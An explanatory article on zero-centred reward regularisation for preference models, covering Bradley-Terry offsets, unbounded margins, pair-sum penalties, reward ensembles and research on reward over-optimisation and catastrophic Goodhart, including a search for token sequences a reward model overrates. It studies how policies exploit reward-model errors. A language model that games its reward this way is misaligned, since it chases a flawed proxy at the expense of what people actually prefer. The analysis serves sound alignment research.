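# Zero-Centred Reward Regularisation: Penalising Offsets and Extreme Scores in Preference Models

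## How preference models are scored, and what their training leaves undetermined

A reward model, also called a preference model, is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Zero-centred reward regularisation adds a term to the model's training loss that holds these scores near zero or stops them growing very large. Standard training does neither, because the people who supply the data only pick the response they prefer from two or more, without scoring any of them.

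Developers use reward models mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first widely used chat assistants. Labellers compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model then learns to write responses that score well. RLHF relies on comparisons because people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numerical ratings in early experiments, while comparisons were almost as useful in tests on synthetic tasks (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*).

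### From text to a score

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and computes for each token a long list of numbers, its hidden state, from which it normally predicts the next token. To make a reward model, developers keep this network as a backbone and attach a small linear head. In the common design, which Lambert (2026) describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the head takes the hidden state h of the last token, by which point the network has processed the whole prompt and response, and computes

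r = w · h + b

where w is a list of learned weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a single constant. Some implementations leave b out. Training usually adjusts the backbone along with the head. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers started from a model that could already write summaries and gave it a head with random weights.

Preference models are trained on prompts with ranked responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so for many pairs there was no response that all of them would prefer.

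Once trained, the reward model can select outputs or train a policy, which is the language model that writes the responses. Selection is simple: sample n responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-n. Training a policy by reinforcement learning takes more care, because a policy that chases the score alone can drift into text on which the score is unreliable. The usual objective is therefore

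average score − β × KL divergence

where KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point, and β sets the price of moving.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The link between scores and choices comes from a statistical model of paired contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that i beats j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Strengths have to be positive and a network's output can be any number, so reward modelling treats the score as the logarithm of the strength, p_i = e^(r_i). Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) then gives

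P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = sigmoid(r_i − r_j)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the parameters that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. For a single pair this is the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) = log(1 + e^−d)

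Here d = r_chosen − r_rejected is the margin. If the chosen response scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the margin is 1, e^−1 is about 0.368, and the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 1/1.368, or 73%. The loss is 0.313. Equal scores give 50% and a loss of 0.693. If the chosen response scores 0.5 and the rejected one 1.5, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice falls to 27% and the loss rises to 1.313. The margin is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a margin of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1.

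*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which applies the method to Atari games and simulated robots, compares it to Elo ratings in chess. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts the result of their game, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change any prediction.

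### The offset that cancels

Reward models have more of this freedom than chess ratings do. Take any reward model r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response, and add a constant C(x) that may differ from prompt to prompt. For each training pair the new margin is

[r(x, y_chosen) + C(x)] − [r(x, y_rejected) + C(x)] = r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)

Both responses answer the same prompt, so C(x) cancels when their scores are subtracted, leaving every predicted probability and the loss unchanged. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore call the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined. The constant b in the linear head is the simplest example. It is added to both scores and cancels, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to b, and training leaves b at its starting value unless some other term changes it.

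Comparisons between responses to different prompts would remove most of the freedom. If a dataset contained enough of them to link all its prompts, only one constant for the whole dataset would remain free. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) argues that nothing in the theory restricts comparisons to a shared prompt, though comparisons are usually between responses to the same prompt.

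For a policy in its ideal form the offset is harmless. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, gives the solution of the KL-penalised objective:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

π_ref is the starting policy, and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. Adding C(x) to the scores multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by e^(C(x)/β), and the policy stays as it was. Best-of-n is just as indifferent, since a constant cannot reorder the candidates for one prompt. Actual training is less forgiving: the same paper warns that without a normalising term the policy's gradient estimates can have high variance, which makes learning unstable. An offset also matters as soon as anyone compares scores across prompts or combines the scores of several reward models.

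The classical Bradley-Terry model has the same problem on a smaller scale. Sun, Shen and Ton give the example of a chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models. It collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. Even that much data determines the log-strengths only up to an additive constant, which analysts remove by convention, for example by requiring the log-strengths to sum to zero. A reward model has no fixed list to sum over, because it must also score responses that nobody has written yet. Anyone who wants its average score to be zero must therefore first decide which responses to average.

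Early RLHF work set the zero point of reward scores in several ways, each time by adjusting the fitted scores and leaving the loss unchanged. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* normalised rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation because the learning problem leaves their position underdetermined. Its successor, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), repeated the adjustment every 100,000 steps of play. It used a standard deviation of 0.05, which its researchers found by trial, because reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of rewards. Ziegler and colleagues normalised scores to mean 0 and variance 1 over responses from the starting language model. (Their labellers picked the best of four responses, but adding a constant to all four scores still leaves the loss unchanged.) For the 2020 summarisation work, OpenAI's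 researchers shifted the scores at the end of training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The InstructGPT team did the same with its labellers' demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning.

A single shift of this kind sets the overall average but does not change how offsets differ between prompts. For example, scores around +50 on one prompt and −50 on another average to zero. *Direct Preference Optimization* describes the earlier practice as giving a zero mean for every prompt, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* report only the overall shift. Dividing by a standard deviation rescales every margin, so the sigmoid of the margin is no longer the preference probability that the model learned.

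### The margin with no upper limit

Suppose a pair has one fixed label from a single judgement. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin d is −(1 − sigmoid(d)), which is minus the probability the model assigns to the rejected answer. That probability is above zero at every finite margin, so a larger margin always reduces the loss, which is 0.313 at a margin of 1, 0.0067 at 5, and 0.000045 at 10.

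Repeated labelling would give the score margin d a finite optimum whenever labellers disagree. If a share q of labellers prefers the first response, the average loss on the pair has slope sigmoid(d) − q and is lowest when the predicted probability equals q. At q = 0.8, the best margin is log 4, about 1.39. But Sun and colleagues point out that a response typically enters only one comparison, so the dataset records a clear win even where ten labellers might have split eight to two.

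The agreement rate among the InstructGPT labellers can be used to roughly estimate a sensible margin. If two people judge independently and each picks the better response with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 72.6% corresponds to q of about 0.84 and a margin of about 1.6. This estimate treats all pairs as equally hard, which they surely are not, and some pairs deserve a much larger margin. Still, a margin of 20 implies odds of 485 million to 1, which no labelling project could justify.

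Over a whole dataset, no finite set of scores minimises the loss when the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the network ranks every training pair correctly. At that setting every margin is positive, so doubling w doubles the margins and lowers the loss, and each further doubling lowers it again. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that the weights of a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on such data grow without limit, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. This result applies directly to a reward model with a frozen backbone, because its head is a linear classifier on the difference between two hidden states. If the backbone is trained along with the head, the growth rate is not established in general, though the doubling argument still holds.

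Logarithmic growth is so slow that going from a thousand steps to a million only doubles the logarithm, and Lambert notes that developers commonly train reward models for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Scores therefore stay finite, but the margin between two responses depends partly on when training stopped, as well as on how strongly people preferred one of them. The InstructGPT team found that its reward model overfitted even within a single pass when it shuffled all comparisons together, because each response could then take part in up to eight separate updates. Processing all the pairs from one prompt at once solved the problem.

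*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* already contained a partial remedy. It assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference between two options is extreme. This assumption caps predicted probabilities at 95% and limits the loss from a mislabelled pair to about 3.0, whereas the plain Bradley-Terry loss has no upper limit. The loss on a correctly ranked pair still falls as the margin grows, however, so the assumption weakens the pressure towards larger margins without setting an optimal one. The same paper also penalised the squared size of the network's weights, which does produce a finite optimum. Nine years later, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) lists preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and proposes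 a different objective whose optimum lies short of certainty.

Unlike an offset, an inflated margin changes the policy. In the ideal solution above, the odds between two responses equal their starting odds times e^(d/β). With β at 1, a margin of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and a margin of 20 multiplies them by about 485 million, which is a serious problem if the score is wrong.

### Pair sum and margin

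A change of variables separates the two gaps. Alongside the margin d, define the pair sum s = r_chosen + r_rejected. The scores are then r_chosen = (s + d)/2 and r_rejected = (s − d)/2. Squaring and adding them gives

r_chosen² + r_rejected² = [(s² + 2sd + d²) + (s² − 2sd + d²)]/4 = (s² + d²)/2

The sum of the two squared scores splits into a part from the pair sum, s, and a part from the margin, d, because the cross terms cancel. Adding a constant C to both scores raises s by 2C and leaves d unchanged. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on d, so this shift does not affect it.

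| Scores (chosen, rejected) | Pair sum s | Margin d | Predicted preference | Bradley-Terry loss | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101, 100 | 201 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 20,201 |
| 0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.5 |
| 10, −10 | 0 | 20 | 99.9999998% | 0.000000002 | 200 |

The pair (101, 100) has the largest scores in the table, but it represents the same mild preference as (0.5, −0.5). Subtracting 100.5 from both scores in the first pair gives the second. The pair (10, −10) has much smaller scores than (101, 100) and is centred on zero, so a penalty on the pair sum would be zero. Its problem is the margin of 20. Subtracting the same number from both scores cannot reduce that margin, and shrinking it changes the preference probability that the model predicts.

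## Why extreme scores invite proxy failure

A reward model's score is a proxy for what people would prefer, and it is sometimes wrong. These errors do little harm until someone uses the scores to select responses. A response can rank first because it is good, because the model overrates it, or both, so picking the top response partly selects for overrating. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

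Write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the reward model's error. The mildest case is the one where V and X are independent and both follow a normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that only a fraction of any gain in score is then real:

real share of the gain = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

If quality and error vary equally, half of the gain in score reflects a gain in true quality, which therefore keeps rising with the score however strongly one selects for high scores. Quality can fall only if the errors have a different distribution or depend on quality.

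### A rare response with a high score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which errors depend on quality. A language model has three possible responses to a prompt, and the score mixes true quality with an irrelevant feature that response C has a lot of.

| Response | How often the model writes it | True quality | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
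| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

C is the worst response but has the highest score. An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal this, because two different responses drawn at random are nearly always A and B, which the scores rank correctly. Ranking accuracy on these random pairs is 92.5%.

Best-of-n selects C whenever it appears among the n samples, which has probability 1 − 0.98^n. It selects B only if all n samples are B, and it selects A otherwise.

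| n | Chance that C wins | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.635 | 0.537 |

The average score rises with every extra sample, but true quality peaks at n = 4, and from n = 19 onwards best-of-n does worse than taking a response at random. This divergence between score and quality is policy over-optimisation. It differs from reward-model overfitting, which some later work also calls over-optimisation, because the reward model stays fixed throughout. C scores only 0.02 higher than A, but best-of-n selects the highest-scoring response however small the gap.

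### The gold-model experiment

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, because they would have to judge responses at every stage. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced them with a gold model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

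In both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimisation went on. Let D be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: gold score = D × (a − kD)

reinforcement learning: gold score = D × (a − k log D)

where a and k are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant a describes the early gain and k describes how strongly the proxy's errors eat into it. Setting the slope to zero puts the best-of-n peak at D = a/(2k), with a height of a²/(4k). At twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the peak is at D = e^(a/k − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

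With the policy and data fixed, k fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of its size, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data gave a substantial improvement, but making four passes over the same data was no better than making one. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a better position, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

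Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score, so the penalty worked much like stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. After the experiments, they also shifted each reward model's scores to give the starting policy an average of zero, so the published curves show over-optimisation in scores that are already centred.

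The experiment leaves out failures caused by mistaken preferences, because the gold model is right by definition. Human labellers can prefer a response that only looks good, and a reward model that matched their preferences perfectly would make the same mistake.

### How later work changed the picture

Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. A simple quadratic in D fitted about as well, so the fit is not strong evidence for the logarithm in the formula.

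Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a law in which the largest achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. √log M fitted the peak gold scores closely, though for the smallest proxy log M did about equally well. Either way, gains grow slowly with data. Across the 500-fold range tested, √log M rises by only 40%. The law also implies that the KL budget should grow with log M, because a policy that moves further than its data supports gains nothing more and risks over-optimisation.

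A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set has not reliably predicted what happens when a policy is optimised against it. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied reward models that write out a judgement. Those that reasoned before answering did better on static tests but were usually worse as a training signal, and partly trained reward models sometimes produced better policies than fully trained ones.

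Not every reward model fails at the sample sizes people use, however. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, drawing up to 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. One of these models showed the familiar rise and fall in quality as n grew, and three others made results worse from the second sample onwards. Ranking accuracy on these tasks predicted the failures nearly as well as a measure designed to predict them. A pool of 32 cannot reveal a flaw that appears once in a thousand responses, so these results are reassuring only for modest values of n.

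### Heavy-tailed errors

Reinforcement learning, unlike best-of-n, responds to the size of a score as well as its rank. It weighs the average score against a KL penalty, and a few enormous scores can dominate that average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when such scores make the penalty ineffective.

The answer depends on the upper tail of the scores, meaning how quickly the probability of a score above x shrinks as x grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if that probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that

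e^(tx) × P(score > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

Financial returns are a standard example of heavy tails. The normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

Suppose the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average. The theorem says that for any target score, however high, and any KL budget above zero, however small, there is a policy that beats the target within the budget. The proof constructs one. Choose a high threshold t and let the new policy produce responses scoring above t with probability m/t, while otherwise behaving as before. Those responses contribute at least m to the average score, and the KL cost is at most about

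(m/t) × log(1 / P(score > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as the threshold rises. For example, if P(score > t) = 1/t³ and m = 10, then at t = 1,000 the new policy uses an extreme response 1% of the time, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. At t = 1,000,000 it does so once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is about 0.0003. The average score rises by at least about 10 in both cases. With an exponential tail, P(score > t) = e^−t, the same change in policy gives a KL divergence of about 10 at any high threshold.

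Kwa and colleagues prove that if true quality is light-tailed, a policy very close to its starting point must also have nearly its starting quality. The score can then grow without limit while quality barely changes, which they call catastrophic Goodhart. This part of the argument does not require error and quality to be independent, but it does assume that the score depends only on the finished text, as it does in ordinary RLHF.

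The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, which might allow real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed value.

The outcome is better with light tails. They prove that if quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as the KL penalty goes to zero. Without independence, this can fail. In their counterexample, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly but makes normally distributed errors on middling ones. The highest scores then belong almost entirely to middling responses with large errors, so selecting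 on them brings no improvement.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for a similar failure with normal distributions. Suppose correct answers have the higher average score but wrong answers have the wider spread. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

n = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

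If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this gives an n of about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, n is about 3,000, and most users would never see the failure. In simulations with this kind of error, Gui and colleagues found that best-of-n could do worse than random choice. Ranking accuracy was 83% in one of the settings where quality eventually declined, so it was a poor warning sign.

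Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and, for Starling, 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. But the chat model was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of 13.35, while raising the average score by about 0.02. This is far from catastrophic Goodhart, although a better search might find a worse sequence.

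Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so heavy tails probably do not explain the decline in the gold-model experiment. Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline to dependence between error and quality, meaning that the features that earn a response an undeserved high score may also make it worse. This seems the most plausible reading, and it suggests that heavy tails are more a risk for future reward models than a cause of past failures. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises making rare responses common, restores a limit on the score. To test this, they had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially or attack the reward model.

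### Centred scores and bounded scores

Subtracting a constant C from every score does nothing about a heavy tail. The probability that U − C exceeds x is the probability that U exceeds x + C, and

e^(tx) × P(U > x + C) = e^(−tC) × [e^(t(x + C)) × P(U > x + C)]

If the original scores are heavy-tailed, the bracketed term grows without limit. It is multiplied by a fixed positive number, so centring leaves the tail as heavy as it was.

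If all scores lie between −B and B, no policy can average more than B, and the theorem no longer applies. Strictly speaking, any real reward model has such a bound, because it only takes texts of limited length and so has a highest possible score. In practice, the danger is a bound so high that the scores below it still behave like heavy-tailed ones.

The bound has to apply to each score separately. Kwa and colleagues find that passing only the average score through a bounded function makes matters worse, because once the average is near the ceiling, the policy can gain more by reducing its KL divergence, and near-optimal policies offer almost no real improvement. Bounding can also introduce errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to limit very large losses.

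Even a well-chosen bound does not make the top-scored response good. The scores in the three-response example already lie between 0.48 and 0.64. Passing them through a sigmoid would keep their order, so best-of-n would choose C as often as before. A hard cap can help by creating ties. With a cap of 0.62, A and C tie. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, A wins most of the time because it is far more common, and average quality approaches 0.88 as n grows. With a cap of 0.63, C still wins and average quality does not improve. Choosing the right cap requires information beyond the scores.

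*Chasing the Tail* (2025) supports the same point with a theoretical analysis in which over-optimisation comes mainly from errors in the highest scores. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) start from scores already scaled to between 0 and 1 and still find that the best selection rule depends on how the scores cluster near the maximum.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, put numbers on what a bound can guarantee. They compare the ideal policy for one reward with the ideal policy for another, such as a proxy and the true reward. If both lie between −B and B, and β is the price of KL divergence, the difference in true reward between the two policies is at most

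(e^(2B/β) / β) × (standard deviation of the true reward) × (root-mean-square difference between the two rewards)

with both averages taken over the starting policy's responses. For B = 1 and β = 1 the first factor is about 7.4. For B = 5 it is about 22,000, and for B = 1 with β = 0.1 it is nearly 5 billion, at which point the guarantee is empty for any realistic error. These are worst-case figures, and actual losses may be far smaller. They do show that a bound on scores means little until one knows β.

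The ideal policy depends only on the ratio of score to β, the KL penalty coefficient, so halving every score has the same effect as doubling β. A magnitude penalty that shrinks all scores equally therefore has no advantage over a stronger KL penalty. To do better, it must shrink undeserved high scores more than deserved ones. The squared penalty is the same for deserved and undeserved scores of equal size, so any such advantage has to come from how the network learns.

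Averaging several reward models has a similar limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, with bounded rewards, a policy trained on the average of n independently drawn models approaches the true reward of a policy trained on the models' expected score, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. Averaging cancels random errors, but if all the models overrate long answers, their average does too, however many models are used. This matches the herding that Eisenstein and colleagues saw in their ensembles. The theorem assumes optimal policies, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test reward hacking or ensembles experimentally.

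Their paper also describes a harmful offset. Suppose the responses to a prompt fall into two groups, such as helpful answers and refusals, and labellers only compare responses within a group. Adding M to every score in the first group and subtracting M from every score in the second leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged but multiplies the policy's odds of choosing the first group over the second by e^(2M/β). With M = 5 and β = 1, that is a factor of about 22,000.

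A penalty on the pair sum would act on this offset, because the offset adds 2M to the sum of every pair in one group and subtracts 2M in the other. But the penalty would pull the sums in both groups towards zero even if people strongly preferred one group to the other. Without comparisons between the groups, there is no way to tell from the training data whether this makes the scores more or less accurate.

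## Penalising the sum of each pair: from reward ensembles to a library option

The pair-sum penalty was first used in reward modelling to fix a problem with ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine several reward models so that a response overrated by one model would not win if the others scored it correctly. Taking the median or minimum score limits the effect of one undeserved high score. But both rules compare scores between models, and Bradley-Terry training leaves each model with its own arbitrary offset C(x) on every prompt.

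### Three models without a common zero

Suppose three reward models score two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. Models 1 and 2 score A higher, by 2 and 1 respectively, and Model 3 scores B higher by 1. Their offsets on this prompt are +10, −6 and +3.

| | A, raw | B, raw | A, centred | B, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 11 | 9 | 1 | −1 |
| Model 2 | −5.5 | −6.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Model 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
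| Median | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Minimum | −5.5 | −6.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Mean | 2.67 | 2 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

The raw median favours B, although two of the three models rank A higher. Model 3 happens to have the middle offset, so the median returns its scores. The minimum returns Model 2's scores because Model 2 has the lowest offset. Subtracting each model's average score over the two responses removes the offsets, and both rules then favour A.

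The mean, by contrast, gives A a lead of 0.67 both before and after centring, because the offsets add the same amount to both responses. A fourth rule that Eisenstein and colleagues tried, the mean minus the standard deviation, does depend on offsets. The standard deviation of A's three scores is 6.7 before centring and 0.6 afterwards, so nearly all of the apparent disagreement about A comes from the offsets.

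For best-of-n there is a remedy that needs no change to training: subtract each model's average over the n candidates. A policy that writes one response at a time offers nothing to average over, and Eisenstein and colleagues put the repair into the training loss instead. In the notation of pair sum s and margin d, the penalised loss for one pair is

loss = −log sigmoid(d) + η s²

with η = 0.01 for both of their preference datasets.

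Their printed formula has the wrong sign. It adds the penalty to the log-likelihood, which training should maximise. That objective has no maximum, because adding a constant to both scores does not change the likelihood but can increase s² without limit. Their stated aim is to push the sum towards zero, which requires subtracting the penalty from the log-likelihood or adding it to a loss. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, part of the documentation of a widely used training library, prints the formula with the correct sign.

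The penalty is lowest when a pair's two scores average zero. This holds whether both responses are excellent or both are poor, so a score of zero marks the middle of the responses people compared and indicates little about quality. That is enough for an ensemble whose members train on the same pairs, because they only need to share a reference point. Models trained on different pairs could again end up with different reference points.

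### What the penalty does to a pair

The gradients show how the two parts of the loss divide the work:

slope with respect to s: 2ηs

slope with respect to d: −(1 − sigmoid(d))

Only the penalty appears in the first line, and only the Bradley-Terry loss appears in the second. If training could adjust the two scores directly, one gradient step of size α would change the sum s to (1 − 4αη)s and the margin d to d + 2α(1 − sigmoid(d)). The sum would shrink by a constant factor at each step, and the margin would grow exactly as it does without the penalty.

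For the scores (101, 100) with η = 0.01, the sum is 201 and the penalty is about 404, while the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.313. The penalty pulls each score down with a slope of 4.02, and the Bradley-Terry loss pushes them apart with a slope of 0.27. Both scores therefore fall until their sum is small. The scores (10, −10) sum to zero, so the penalty has zero slope and does not reduce the margin of 20.

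The study notes in 1Cademy's *Regularized Pairwise Loss Function for Reward Model Training* present the squared sum as a way to keep scores from becoming too large, but it does this only for scores that are large in the same direction. Limiting d requires a separate penalty on each score or some other change to the loss.

The penalty applies to each pair separately, so opposite offsets on two prompts are both penalised even though they average to zero. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, later chose a looser condition and penalised only the average over a whole batch.

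### Side effects through shared parameters

Real training adjusts the weights of a network, and every weight affects many scores at once. The simplest case is a linear head, r = w · h + b, on a frozen backbone. Call the hidden states of the two responses h_c and h_r. One gradient step on the penalty alone changes w by −2αηs(h_c + h_r), and the margin of the same pair then changes by

−2αηs × (|h_c|² − |h_r|²)

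where |h| is the length of the vector h. The margin stays put only if the two hidden states are equally long. If s is positive and the chosen response has the longer hidden state, the penalty shrinks the margin; if the rejected response has the longer one, the penalty enlarges it. The same step also moves the margins of other pairs. The constant b, to which the Bradley-Terry loss is indifferent, now receives a gradient of 4ηs and can absorb an offset common to all prompts without touching any margin. It cannot correct prompts one by one.

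When a linear head's weights w separate the training pairs, doubling w always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss, so without the penalty the margins can grow without limit. With the penalty, doubling w and b also doubles every pair's sum and quadruples the penalty, so the margins can keep growing only if every training pair's sum stays at exactly zero.

For example, suppose that every pair's sum equals its margin and that training can only scale the two together. With η = 0.01, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.8. If the sum is only a tenth of the margin, the loss is lowest at about 6.6. If a flexible backbone learns to make every sum zero, no finite margin minimises the loss, and margins can grow as they would without the penalty. The penalty may therefore restrain margins in practice, but how much depends on the network and the data.

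Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, analyse another side effect. For a linear head, the penalty discourages sensitivity to what the two responses in a pair share, such as the prompt's topic. They model the midpoints and differences of the hidden states as independent normal variables and prove that a small penalty can improve the head's direction. The head's accuracy at classifying single responses as chosen or rejected rises in proportion to the coefficient, while the Bradley-Terry loss rises only with the coefficient's square. This gain requires the penalty to rotate the head's weight vector w, because rescaling w alone does not change accuracy. The theorem assumes a fully optimised head and simplified data, so it shows how centring could help, but not by how much.

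### What the ensemble experiment tested

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The versions differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each version five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

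Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used preference pairs. The third was to write news summaries that are faithful to the article. Its reward models learned from labels on single responses, so they had no arbitrary offset and needed no penalty.

The models in each group of 25 performed similarly on ordinary validation data. At 3 billion parameters, ranking accuracy on the Reddit task averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often disagreed when choosing the best of 16 summaries. Two models with the same pretraining seed picked the same summary 57% of the time, compared with 40% for two models with different pretraining seeds.

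Each ensemble combined five models with 3 billion parameters each. In some ensembles the models shared a pretraining seed and differed only in fine-tuning, while in others they differed in pretraining too. The table gives the share of prompts on which best-of-n beat the starting policy, as scored by a larger T5 reward model. The value of n was 64 for Reddit and 32 for the assistant task.

| Combination rule | Reddit, same pretraining | Reddit, different pretraining | Assistant, same pretraining | Assistant, different pretraining |
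|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |

Every ensemble improved on the single reward model, which averaged 85.3% on Reddit and 77.9% on the assistant task, and variety in pretraining helped more than variety in fine-tuning. The mean ranks first in all four columns, which matters for judging the penalty because it is the only rule here whose rankings do not depend on offsets. The cautious rules, which need a common zero, were slightly ahead only with smaller models on the Reddit task.

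The experiment therefore shows that ensembles help, but it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. Eisenstein and colleagues had a good mathematical reason to include the penalty, but they did not compare ensembles trained with and without it.

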